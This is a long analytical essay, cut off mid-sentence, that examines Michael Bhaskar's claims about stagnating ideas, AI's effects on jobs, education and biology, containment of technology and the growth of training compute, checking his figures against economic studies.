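# Michael Bhaskar on AI and technological progress: his interviews, talks and essays

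## Who Michael Bhaskar is, and his case that big ideas are slowing down

Michael Bhaskar is a British writer and publisher who works on artificial intelligence at Microsoft. He read English literature at Oxford, and in 2015 he founded the publishing company Canelo with Iain Millar and Nick Barreto. Canelo mainly publishes commercial genre fiction, in digital and print. In February, Canelo (2024) announced that Bhaskar had left his full-time post at the end of 2023 and would become a non-executive director. In November, Canelo (2024) announced its sale to DK, best known for illustrated reference books. By then Bhaskar had written two books about publishing, *The Content Machine* and *Curation*, and two about technology.

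Bhaskar came to AI through DeepMind, the London laboratory that belongs to Google's parent company. He spent two years there as a consultant writer in residence, according to the biographical note beside his own summary of *Human Frontiers*. He now leads MAI Futures, a team at Microsoft AI that does scenario planning and "horizon scanning", according to GSpeakers' *Michael Bhaskar keynote speaker*, a speakers' bureau page. The interviewer in Walter Scott's *Why AI heralds the next Industrial Revolution* (2026), a conversation at an Edinburgh investment firm's conference, introduced him in the same role. Part of his job is therefore to explain the effects of AI on behalf of a company that sells it. He gave his earliest long interview on technology in 2022, when he still worked at Canelo.

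### The Coming Wave

Most readers know Bhaskar through *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and later chief executive of Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* argues that AI and related technologies, including engineered biology, will spread quickly because political and commercial incentives both encourage it, and that they will create great wealth and weaken the nation-state. Suleyman and Bhaskar say governments will then have to choose between leaving powerful tools open to everyone, which risks catastrophe, and watching everyone closely enough to prevent it, which leads to dystopia. Avoiding both outcomes depends on containment, which means the ability to control or limit a technology at any stage and, if necessary, to close it down.

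Outside readers cannot tell which parts of *The Coming Wave* Bhaskar wrote or which of its views are his alone, especially because his co-author, Mustafa Suleyman, narrates it. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, the chapter that Rowe (2025) reprinted for the publisher, the "I" is a technologist who has helped to build powerful systems and feels responsible for them. The credit line reads "with Michael Bhaskar", and the publisher's summary attributes the argument to Suleyman. Bhaskar put his name to the book and presumably agrees with its main argument, but what he has written and said by himself is better evidence of his opinions.

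### Big ideas and the nuclear benchmark

The fullest early source is *Michael Bhaskar on Big Ideas and the Great Stagnation*, a February 2022 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The hosts, Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, questioned him about his 2021 book *Human Frontiers: The Future of Big Ideas in an Age of Small Thinking*, which argues that the flow of world-changing ideas has slowed since about the 1970s. The economist Tyler Cowen had already named a "great stagnation" in growth and technology. Bhaskar noticed that philosophers and anthropologists were making similar complaints about their own fields, and he set out to connect these observations. He told the hosts that ideas lie a layer deeper than economics or technology.

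Bhaskar defines a big idea as one that moves a "human frontier", the limit of what people can know, make or do. He thinks researchers can partly measure this by ranking patents or scientific papers by how often later work cites them and looking at the top 5 or 1 per cent. In the interview he called such a score necessary but not sufficient. His summary of the book illustrates the slowdown with transport. Within roughly one lifetime people went from walking and riding horses to landing on the moon. Since then every existing mode of transport has become safer and cleaner, but no new one has appeared. He sees the same pattern in music, painting and political thought, where nobody has a clear idea of what might come after liberal democracy. He has always made an exception for digital technology.

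An idea, in his account, passes through three stages. Someone conceives it, usually by combining older ideas in a new way. Then somebody has to execute it, by writing the paper or building the prototype. Last comes "purchase", when people adopt it widely, and an idea that never gets that far does not count as big. His example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The notion of innate rights had been in circulation since at least the Enlightenment; a United Nations committee under Eleanor Roosevelt turned it into a text, and the General Assembly adopted it within a few years of the war. (Bhaskar said 1947. The vote was in December 1948.)

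His benchmark for how quickly a big idea can become a working technology is nuclear power. Ernest Rutherford worked out the structure of the atom in 1911. The idea of a chain reaction came in 1933, a proof of concept in the late 1930s, and the first bomb test in the summer of 1945. The Manhattan Project's X-10 graphite reactor in Tennessee was running during the war, and Calder Hall in England was supplying electricity to the grid by the mid-1950s. In about forty years, a theory that a handful of people understood had become a power source and a threat to everybody. Computing developed at a similar pace. Alan Turing published his founding paper in the mid-1930s, and working machines followed about a decade later.

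The comparison is vivid, but it sets a very high standard. Bhaskar himself said the war put the full weight of society behind both technologies, and he called the circumstances almost unique. A period chosen for its speed will make nearly any other look slow, so the nuclear story is much better evidence of what is possible under extreme pressure than of what is normal.

His claims about energy call for similar caution. Following the writer J. Storrs Hall, he describes an "Adams curve" of energy use per person that rose for generations and went flat around 1970. *Human Frontiers* says that if the rise had continued, people would now have about thirty times as much energy, probably from new forms of nuclear power. But thirtyfold growth in fifty years requires roughly 7 per cent a year, so the shortfall reflects a bold extrapolation as well as any failure of invention. The book's spending figures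 are stronger evidence. It says the US government has spent an average of about $500 million a year on fusion since 1953, and that all American energy research comes to about $27 billion a year, less than Americans spend on pet food.

### Bell Labs and the causes of the slowdown

Bhaskar's model of a good place for ideas is Bell Labs, the research arm of the company that held the American telephone monopoly. It hired large numbers of scientists and gave them a freedom he called "almost ridiculous" for such a buttoned-up business. They produced the transistor, information theory and the laser. He regards DeepMind as a rough equivalent for this century, though he has some personal stake in that judgement. He worries that there are too few such laboratories. By his estimate, their number has hardly changed since the late 1940s, though the world economy is now many times larger, and nearly all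 of them now belong to technology companies. Drug companies, he said, leave this kind of work to start-ups and government-funded science.

Bhaskar sorts the causes of the slowdown into two groups, the first of which concerns the structure of knowledge. People find the easier ideas first, and each advance adds to what a beginner must learn before reaching the frontier, a problem economists call the burden of knowledge. Bhaskar reckons that a researcher now needs almost fifteen years of work before applying for a grant, and by then has specialised too narrowly to be likely to have an idea that changes the field. Nobody arrives at something like natural selection, he said, while "studying this one tiny molecule". Papers and patents have more and more authors, and grant recipients are getting older.

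His other causes are social. Companies must show returns every quarter, and academics must collect citations, which go mostly to work in established areas. Max Planck spent twenty years apparently producing nothing before he changed physics, and a young physicist who tried that now would not get a job. Tolerance for failure has also shrunk. Bhaskar said that roughly the first fifteen liver-transplant patients died, and that a modern trial would have stopped well before that many deaths.

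*Human Frontiers* also blames a free-rider problem, in which inventors capture only a small share of the value they create and so invest too little. Moorhouse pointed out that this was equally true a century ago, so it cannot explain a decline. Bhaskar answered that earlier firms and universities hardly measured their returns at all, whereas now everyone optimises for a narrow set of metrics. The reply is plausible, but it moves the explanation from free riding to measurement, and he gave no evidence on when measurement began to have this effect.

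### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The strongest quantitative support for Bhaskar comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth in productivity = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers climbs, output per researcher must be falling. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chip density has grown by about 35 per cent a year for half a century, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find*, a critical account of the paper. Bloom and his co-authors used the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms to estimate the effective number of researchers, which grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Each researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to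 the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, a fall of some 7 per cent a year. For major American crops, yields rose a steady 1.5 per cent a year from 1969 to 2009 while research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold. Bhaskar was already well into his research when the paper appeared, and he greeted it as a fully worked example of what he was describing.

Later work has made the inference less secure. The identity treats whatever moves productivity as an "idea", so a better seed that farmers never buy would count as a failure of research. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted ideas more directly, using 45 years of data on US firms' patents. Patents per unit of research input have risen on average, but firms' growth has weakened once the economists control for patenting. In Asterisk's account of the study, the average firm's ratio of patents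 to research spending is about 50 per cent higher than in 1977, though the data are too noisy to be sure of a rise, and "breakthrough" patents per dollar have tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough when its text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, likewise found that returns to research rose sharply, though research also seems to go out of date faster.

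Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may patent more readily than they used to and much basic science is never patented. Bhaskar told the hosts that ideas had become harder both to conceive and to roll out. Even with that caveat about patents, these results weaken the first claim and support the second. If Fort and colleagues are right, conception and execution inside firms are working fairly well, and the problem is in purchase, where good inventions no longer win markets as they did. That finding fits Bhaskar's three stages more easily than it fits his emphasis on the burden of knowledge, at least for commercial research.

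Publishers Weekly called *Human Frontiers* (2021) an "uneven survey" with "meandering and alarmist" execution, and said its closing appeal to responsibility "falls flat". The short review criticizes the book's presentation more than its evidence. "Alarmist" is an odd word for Bhaskar, who concludes his own summary by predicting that the stagnation will probably end.

### Whether understanding has a limit

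If ideas are getting harder to find, they might one day run out. Moorhouse asked Bhaskar about the physicist David Deutsch's view, as Moorhouse understood it, that progress has no fixed limit. Physics may have slowed because little remains to discover, or because researchers are stuck at an early stage with far more still to find. Bhaskar thought both explanations were partly true, but he disagreed with Deutsch about how much the human brain can understand. It has poor senses and a weak working memory, and he found it "colossally arrogant" to suppose that a randomly evolved survival mechanism could understand everything that might exist.

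Moorhouse answered that instruments extend the senses and storage extends memory. He also said that a cheap phone can in principle compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and that minds may be universal in the same way. He challenged Bhaskar to describe a task that some other mind could do but a human mind never could. Bhaskar replied that the demand is paradoxical, since people may be unable even to imagine what lies beyond them. He added that much of human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions, which makes it look specific rather than general. He said he did not hold this opinion strongly and expected Deutsch to demolish it.

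Bhaskar's main thesis does not depend on his winning this argument. The comparison with computers concerns what a mind could do with unlimited time, but researchers have careers of about forty years, so even a universal mind can slow down when each new result takes longer to reach. Bhaskar made a related point about painting, where there are endless ways to put paint on canvas but perhaps only a few that would change the history of art. Whether better tools and institutions could keep progress going indefinitely does depend on who is right.

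### Danger, stagnation and collapse

Faster progress may also bring dangerous technology sooner. Moorhouse raised this concern from the perspective of longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future matter most. For longtermists, the direction of progress may matter more than its arriving a few decades early, and speeding everything up could do harm. Bhaskar conceded that there is nothing innately good about a big idea, and that his own favourite example had given humanity the capacity to destroy itself. He still thought big ideas were good on balance, because everything worth having depends on earlier ones and because stopping is the greater danger: "every civilization that basically has stagnated in the past has collapsed."

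This claim does not hold up well historically. Tokugawa Japan had almost no population growth from the early eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, and it ended in a change of regime followed by rapid industrialisation. Song China was among the most inventive societies of its age and fell to the Mongols in 1279. The claim also lacks a comparison group, because nearly every society before 1800 was stagnant by modern standards. Nearly every state of that time has since disappeared, so stagnation and disappearance would go together even if neither caused the other. Bhaskar also says collapse comes "sooner or later", which makes a counterexample almost impossible to find. Where stagnation and collapse did coincide, war or a failing harvest may have caused both.

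Other arguments in the same exchange are stronger. Righetti sketched one from a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner on growth and existential risk. If there is a fixed yearly chance of an asteroid strike, a society that stops developing will eventually be hit, while one that continues may learn to deflect the asteroid, even if development carries dangers of its own. Bhaskar added that without abundant clean energy, rich countries would have to tell people in India that they cannot live as the rich have lived for fifty years. These are reasons to want particular capabilities, such as planetary defence or cheap clean power, but they do not show that speeding up every field at once is safe, which was Moorhouse's question. Bhaskar admitted that he did not "even begin to have good answers" on managing dangerous ideas, a subject his book did not cover.

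### "Who is the 'we'?"

At the beginning of the interview, Bhaskar said he was in the very early stages of a project on the governance of technology "to avoid long term bad outcomes". He did not name it, but the description fits *The Coming Wave*, which appeared the following year. The work had given him what he called a bugbear, the common claim by writers on technology that we can ultimately control it because we created it. "Who is the 'we'?" he asked. He argued that humanity does not act as a single agent, because people have different incentives and work at cross purposes. The real problem, in his view, is how the world could form a "we" able to take on the task.

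This describes a collective-action problem well, and it identifies a common mistake, the assumption that because somebody could stop this, we will stop it if we have to. But it proves less than it may seem to. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments with conflicting interests phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without merging into one agent. Bhaskar's own story about the Universal Declaration is also a partial counterexample, although a declaration binds nobody. The ozone treaty dealt with a few industrial chemicals for which substitutes were on the way. AI has many more uses, and many more people want it, so the treaty shows that governments can coordinate, but not whether they will do so on AI.

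Bhaskar expects many of this century's big ideas to be ways of coping with earlier ones. His example was governing AI, which he said nobody really knows how to do and which needs a big idea in politics, law and ethics. This is in tension with his claim that new political ideas have stopped appearing. If they have, the one AI requires will be hard to find, and the technology will keep advancing in the meantime.

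### AI as the way out

The same technology was his main reason for hope. He also pointed to the growing number of countries that can do research at the frontier, and in his summary of the book he predicted that new tools and this wider base would open up new possibilities within 20 or 30 years. His evidence on AI in 2022 was modest but well chosen. DeepMind had effectively solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting a protein's shape, and had worked with mathematicians to find new ideas. A separate learning system, trained on about three million materials science papers, had predicted new materials and learned the structure of the periodic table without being taught it. Such a system does not need fifteen years to reach the frontier. Bhaskar has since made the point more strongly. At the event that Walter Scott hosted in 2026, he said that without AI "some kind of stagnation becomes the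 norm".

In mathematics, what Bhaskar predicted has happened sooner than he expected. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. Mathematics is a favourable case because a machine can verify the answer, which isn't possible in politics and the arts, where Bhaskar also considers progress stuck.

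Mathematicians have meanwhile disputed whether this is the kind of progress that matters. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the discipline's best-known prize, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They granted that AI can now solve major open problems, but objected that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding. The Chinese business outlet Yicai set out their objection at length in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). They argued that the effort to solve a famous problem normally yields new concepts, which lecturers then simplify until students can use them, and that companies racing from one answer to the next leave no time for this.

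The Riemann proof came two months later and fitted the complaint closely. Alpöge tried to write a version that people could read, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, had already argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections would not hold up over time. He wrote that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that the classification of finite simple groups already fills more pages than any one person can absorb. In his view, it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces.

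Bhaskar's three stages help show where the disagreement lies. Claude and Alpöge have executed a proof, and number theorists can use the result immediately, because many published theorems assumed the hypothesis and now hold without that assumption. But number theorists do not yet have a method they can explain to a student or apply to another problem, and until they do, the ideas in those 17 million lines have no purchase.

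## The Schroders interview on The Coming Wave: work, education, biology and robots

Late in 2023, probably in December, Bhaskar discussed *The Coming Wave* on a podcast made by the investment manager Schroders. The transcript has no date, but Bhaskar says the book had a different title until "January of this year", and one of his hosts says ChatGPT came out a little over a year earlier. Peter Harrison, the firm's chief executive, led the conversation, and three colleagues joined in. The hosts were friendly, since the book had just been shortlisted for a prize that Schroders backs with the Financial Times.

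### A chief executive's staff for everyone

In 2022 Bhaskar had valued AI mainly as a tool for researchers, but now he described it as help for everybody. He told Harrison that AI is turning intelligence into a commodity and making it almost limitless. Only a few chief executives and world leaders have lawyers, a personnel department and advisers to call on, and Bhaskar asked his hosts to imagine everyone having that much support. He thought this would probably free societies from low growth and stalled health outcomes, but that it would also help people with bad goals.

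The comparison leaves out part of what makes a chief executive powerful. Harrison's lawyers matter because he can sign contracts and spend the firm's money, and someone with the same advice but no capital can do much less with it. Some advice also loses its value when both sides have it, as when two neighbours in a boundary dispute each have an excellent AI lawyer.

Bhaskar thought AI would have to act, not just give advice, to bring the disruption he expected. He used the book's term artificial capable intelligence (ACI) for systems that can carry out complex goals with little supervision. He thought people moved too quickly from the chatbots of the time to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. ACI is the stage between them. He expected two of its first uses to be legal and financial advice. Both are expensive, and a system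 could provide them after reading every law and precedent.

His co-author Suleyman (2023) had already proposed a test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, which was to give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A person could approve some steps and sign documents, but the AI would have to design products, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing. Suleyman thought this could be as little as two years away. Two and a half years later he was still calling ACI the next big milestone, as Agarwal (2026) reported in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. The test is usefully concrete, but profit also depends on competitors, so if thousands of equally capable AIs tried it at once, most would fail.

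### Tasks, roles and the 90 per cent

Alex Tedder, who heads global equities at Schroders, asked whether AI would eventually eliminate most tasks. Bhaskar replied that a role is more than the tasks that make it up, and that tasks are far easier to automate, a distinction he said has comforted many people. But he called it wishful thinking to suppose that most roles contain something ineffable that a machine could never recreate. He guessed that perhaps 10 per cent of an organisation's staff, or 5, or even 1, have irreplaceable roles. Even at 10 per cent, nine in ten roles in many organisations might slowly disappear over about twenty years, which he thought too fast for society to adapt.

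The distinction is sound, but the percentages are guesses, and Bhaskar's later conclusions depend on inferring what employers will do from what machines could do. Demand for work can rise when it becomes cheaper. Suppose AI halves the hours a lawyer needs to draft a contract. If clients then order three times as many contracts, the firm needs 50 per cent more hours of legal work, but if they order only a fifth more, it needs 40 per cent fewer. Bhaskar doesn't estimate how demand would change. He does acknowledge other obstacles to replacing workers, saying that lawyers and financial advisers are good at defending their place in society and that clients may not trust a machine.

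Nils Rode, another of the hosts, said that when machines replaced farm workers, people moved into new kinds of jobs. Bhaskar broadly agreed, and said that undervalued roles could also gain in status. His 90 per cent figure therefore covers existing roles that vanish, without subtracting new ones, so it is not a forecast of 90 per cent unemployment. He worried most about the speed of the change.

### Employment by 2026

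A steady loss of 90 per cent over twenty years would remove about 11 per cent of the remaining roles each year, and so about a quarter of them between the interview and June 2026. American payroll data show no such decline. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Employment rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most work that a language model could do. Both figures are probably too high, because the sample includes only firms that survived throughout. The data count against a steady decline, but Bhaskar expected gradual change followed by a late transformation, and they do not rule that out.

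Young workers have done much worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employers have mostly hired fewer beginners, and dismissals have not risen much. The losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work.

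*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of their results, suggests a reason. Young people have lost ground in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice. Tacit knowledge is close to the ineffable element that Bhaskar dismissed, and for now employers are paying for more of it. But people have to start as beginners to acquire it, so a long freeze on junior hiring would eventually reduce the number of workers who have it.

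Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not say that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds in jobs with little exposure to AI fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent. In jobs where AI could more easily replace people, it fell only from 3.2 to 3 per cent. If AI were the main cause, the rate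 should have fallen more in the jobs where AI could more easily replace people. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had exceeded 5 per cent during the pandemic, when firms may have hired too many people.

The two studies measure different things. Statistics Canada used a labour force survey and a much wider age range, while the American economists counted full-time employees at larger-than-average firms. Canadian companies have also been slow to adopt AI. About 19 per cent use it, up from 12 per cent a year earlier, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that almost 90 per cent of companies that use AI report no change in the size of their workforce. With so few companies using AI, even a real effect would be hard to find in national figures.

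Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, said AI is no doubt redefining jobs but may not be eliminating entire ones. Bhaskar began with the same distinction between tasks and roles. So far the evidence supports that distinction better than his claim that it offers only temporary comfort, though the twenty-year period he gave runs until 2043.

### The 300-trillion-dollar economy

Bhaskar thought there would at least be plenty of money to share. He said that if the world managed only a third as much growth over the next fifty years as over the last fifty, it would still have a 300-trillion-dollar economy. World output was then about $100 trillion. To triple in fifty years it would have to grow by about 2.2 per cent a year. Growth over the previous half-century averaged roughly 3 per cent, and a third of that is 1 per cent:

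$100 trillion × 1.01^50 ≈ $165 trillion

This is little more than half his figure. The most charitable reading is that he meant output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By that measure, the world economy was already worth about $175 trillion, and fifty years of 1 per cent growth would bring it to almost $290 trillion. He may instead have meant that growth would be a third slower, as 2 per cent a year would give about $270 trillion. Before removing inflation, past growth ran at over 6 per cent a year, and a third of that rate would also bring the total close to $300 trillion, but much of the increase would then be higher prices.

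At market prices, ordinary growth would produce a world economy of roughly $300 trillion. Gallup's *The Coming $100 Trillion* forecasts growth of 2.5 per cent a year from a base of $120 trillion in 2025, and at that rate the world economy would pass $300 trillion in the early 2060s. Bhaskar concluded that even a drastic slowdown would leave "a far richer planet", but with the population likely to grow by about a quarter, an economy of $165 trillion would make the average person less than a third richer after half a century.

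He added that even a modest rise in productivity from AI could bring in trillions more each year, and that governments would have to decide where the money went. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimates a far smaller productivity rise than Brynjolfsson does, according to Fortune (2026). Harrison asked whether capitalism could cope if the gains went mostly to the owners of AI, and also suggested discussing synthetic biology. Bhaskar discussed the biology but did not answer the question about ownership.

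### Schools without a curriculum

Rode asked what people should learn now that would still help them in ten years. Bhaskar mostly described how they would learn. He said everyone at a recent conference on AI in education wanted to know how to fit AI into the curriculum, and he had told them that "a curriculum goes out of the window". He expects AI to tailor lessons to each person and education to continue throughout life. He thinks schools will survive because children also learn there to sit quietly for ten minutes and to negotiate with friends in the playground. He expects this part of schooling to matter more, and thinks society will still agree on a few things everyone must learn.

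Bhaskar offered no evidence for this forecast, and it conflates two uses of a curriculum. A good AI tutor could change the pace and order of lessons for each child. But employers and universities also rely on a curriculum to know what a qualification means, and it gives citizens some common knowledge. Better tutoring removes neither need. His emphasis on social learning fits the American employment data better, since textbook knowledge is what AI reproduces most easily. His answer also did not resolve Rode's question, and his own forecast makes it harder to answer, because if most present roles disappear, nobody can say which skills a tailored education should teach.

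### Biology and robots

Bhaskar said people who talk only about AI miss much of what is happening. He sees AI as the centrepiece of a wider wave that includes biology and robotics, because machine learning is solving hard problems in both. The immune system, he said, is too intricate for a human brain to grasp but well suited to machine learning. This applies his 2022 argument about the limits of understanding to a practical problem. Researchers can also use what they learn to edit genomes and build new organisms, making life a "malleable platform". Suleyman and Bhaskar likewise treat synthetic biology as a general technique with endless uses, and they think this breadth makes such technologies harder to contain.

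Bhaskar is interested in robots partly because he thinks human intelligence depends on having a body, and many AI researchers have suspected that machines need something similar. For decades robots could help build cars but would crush an egg when picking it up. He said learning systems are now overcoming that problem, and robot prices are falling quickly, though more slowly than chip prices. Charlotte Wood, Schroders' head of innovation, asked why robots should look like people. He answered that people have built warehouses and most other places for human bodies, so a general-purpose helper needs a similar shape, although specialised machines will do better in places designed for them.

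He then cited a forecast by an investor, apparently Vinod Khosla (the transcript garbles the name), that there would be a billion humanoid robots within 20 to 30 years. To make the number seem less absurd, Bhaskar imagined telling somebody in 1890, when Germany had a few three-wheeled motor cars, that there would be a billion cars in fifty years. He admitted that it took "slightly more than 50 years", but it took about 120 years. The world had some tens of millions of motor vehicles in 1940 and reached a billion only around 2010.

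The history of cars therefore shows that a strange new machine can become universal, but it doesn't support the timetable. A billion robots in 25 years would mean making an average of 40 million a year, a little under half the motor industry's current output, in an industry that had barely begun. Smartphones are a better precedent for speed, since they reached a billion users within about five years of the first iPhone. But phones are small and cheap, and they don't have to handle fragile objects such as eggs.

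### Containment, regulation and war

The book's earlier title was *Containment Is Not Possible*. Bhaskar told Harrison that the title was a provocation and that people must find a way to make containment work. He thought this would be extremely hard for several reasons. Societies have contained very few technologies and have not done well even with nuclear weapons. AI is software, so it can cross the world instantly. The rewards are so large that if the United States held back, China would continue, and if both stopped, somebody else would step in.

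He also said that only five to ten organisations could then build a leading model from scratch, and that this number might fall. But others, he said, were recreating such models within months, sometimes weeks, and releasing them openly. Rules for a few large laboratories would therefore gain some time, but they would not control the copies.

Bhaskar rejected two simple solutions, a worldwide pause and a single agreed set of human values to build into every system, saying that neither is going to happen. He compared containment to a puzzle in which different people work on technical safety, audits, regulation and diplomacy until the pieces add up to something useful. His reasons for hope included the Montreal Protocol and the limited number of nuclear weapons. In 2022 he had asked who the "we" that controls technology could be. In this interview he relied on many separate efforts, which need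 no single "we", but he did not explain what would happen if an essential piece were missing.

The technical safeguards also have limits. Bhaskar hoped that AI would help to detect engineered viruses and produce vaccines quickly, and he mentioned research on "provably safe" systems with mathematical guarantees. But a proof covers only what its designers specify. When Tedder asked about coding in a rule against killing, Bhaskar replied that Isaac Asimov's robot stories show how quickly fixed rules run into contradictions. He preferred the approach of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose systems would learn what is right. Bhaskar pointed out that a terrorist also believes he is acting ethically, so this approach leaves open whose idea of right the systems should learn.

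Bhaskar's greatest fear about war was misunderstanding. Autonomous weapons would make fighting cheaper, and if AI systems controlled whole arsenals, people might not be able to work out afterwards what had triggered a strike.

Much of this falls to governments. Bhaskar said that a good outcome would need "incredibly competent governments everywhere around the world", and admitted that this was a lot to ask. It will be even harder to achieve if the book is right that the same technologies weaken the state. He was encouraged by how quickly politicians had responded, and said that two years earlier he would not have believed that President Biden would sign an executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, despite the French and German resistance that Bhaskar had mentioned.

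## The 2026 Edinburgh talk: computing power, cyberattacks and limits on superintelligence

Bhaskar gave his most recent long interview before an audience of professional investors at the Edinburgh conference of the investment firm Walter Scott. Tom Miedema, one of the firm's managers, asked the questions. Walter Scott published the transcript on 26 August 2026, but the recording probably dates from May. In it, Bhaskar says Microsoft merged its Copilot teams about seven weeks earlier, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that merger with Suleyman in March, in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*.

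Bhaskar spoke as a Microsoft employee and told the audience he was also a shareholder. He indicated that some answers were his own views. He said there was probably a "more diplomatic corporate line" before defending the company's spending, and he used similar words before criticising the number of different Copilots and before predicting trouble in cybersecurity. He mostly said "we" when discussing superintelligence, so that part is best read as the company's position, which he shares.

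### From compute to agents

Miedema first asked what had changed in AI over the previous year. Bhaskar began his answer with the growth since 2010 in compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made deep learning famous in 2012, was trained on two graphics processors (GPUs). Developers now commonly link 100,000 far better ones for a single training run. He said engineers have also sped up the memory that feeds the chips and the connections between them, improvements that people miss when they consider only the chips.

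More compute matters because of the scaling laws, measured regularities by which models improve predictably as they grow. In the best-known version, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a language model's error in predicting text falls as a small power of the compute spent on training it:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

A thousand times as much compute therefore cuts the error by about 29 per cent. Bhaskar said that if you believe in these laws, compute "basically explains everything". But the laws describe prediction error, and nobody can tell from them which jobs a model with 29 per cent less error could do.

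In his account of the past year, Bhaskar also described a change in how language models are trained. They first learn by guessing the next word. Developers then added reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for correct answers and, over many attempts, comes to favour approaches that work. This produced "reasoning models", and Bhaskar thinks the upgrade of Anthropic's Claude Opus in November 2025 was probably the biggest breakthrough since ChatGPT. Such models can run agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only giving advice. He said people at conferences had been announcing the age of agents since 2024, but that it had only arrived about six months before his talk.

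The figures support him on reasoning models but suggest that compute alone does not explain progress. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning and has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to *Trends in AI* (2026). Training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout the period since 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

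Some improvements in method do depend on scale, however. In an experiment described in the same article, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. This supports a weaker version of Bhaskar's emphasis on compute, since a good idea may show its value only when somebody has enough compute to run it at scale.

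He measured progress by the length of task that an agent can complete alone, which he called probably the most important benchmark in AI. He put it at nearly a day for the best coding agents, up from a couple of minutes a few years earlier, and said AGI would have to handle tasks of about a month. The best-known chart of this kind, from the evaluator METR, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. Its headline figure is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and an employer would want much higher reliability before handing over a month's work.

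### A trillionfold, then a thousandfold

Bhaskar told the investors that compute for training the leading models had risen a trillionfold since 2010, a figure he said his team had calculated, and that the team forecast up to another thousandfold increase by the end of 2028. Both figures appear in a Microsoft AI article of 8 April that Suleyman alone signed. *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026) counts from 10^14 operations for an early deep learning model to more than 10^26 for the largest models of 2025. Those numbers are for single training runs, but Bhaskar applied the increase to all the compute available "around the world".

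A trillionfold rise over sixteen years is about 5.6 times a year, a little above Epoch AI's fivefold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found slower growth over a longer record, at 4.1 times a year for notable models since 2010, which compounds to less than a two-billionfold rise over fifteen years. Much of the gap comes from the choice of starting model. AlexNet needed roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, and the largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, by Epoch AI's estimate, a billionfold increase in thirteen years. To reach a trillion, Suleyman has to start with a model that took thousands of times fewer operations to train than AlexNet.

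The forecast has a bigger problem. A thousandfold rise between May 2026 and the end of 2028 requires growth of about 14 times a year. Bhaskar spoke of compute "globally", but Suleyman's article predicts a thousandfold rise in effective compute, which researchers define like this:

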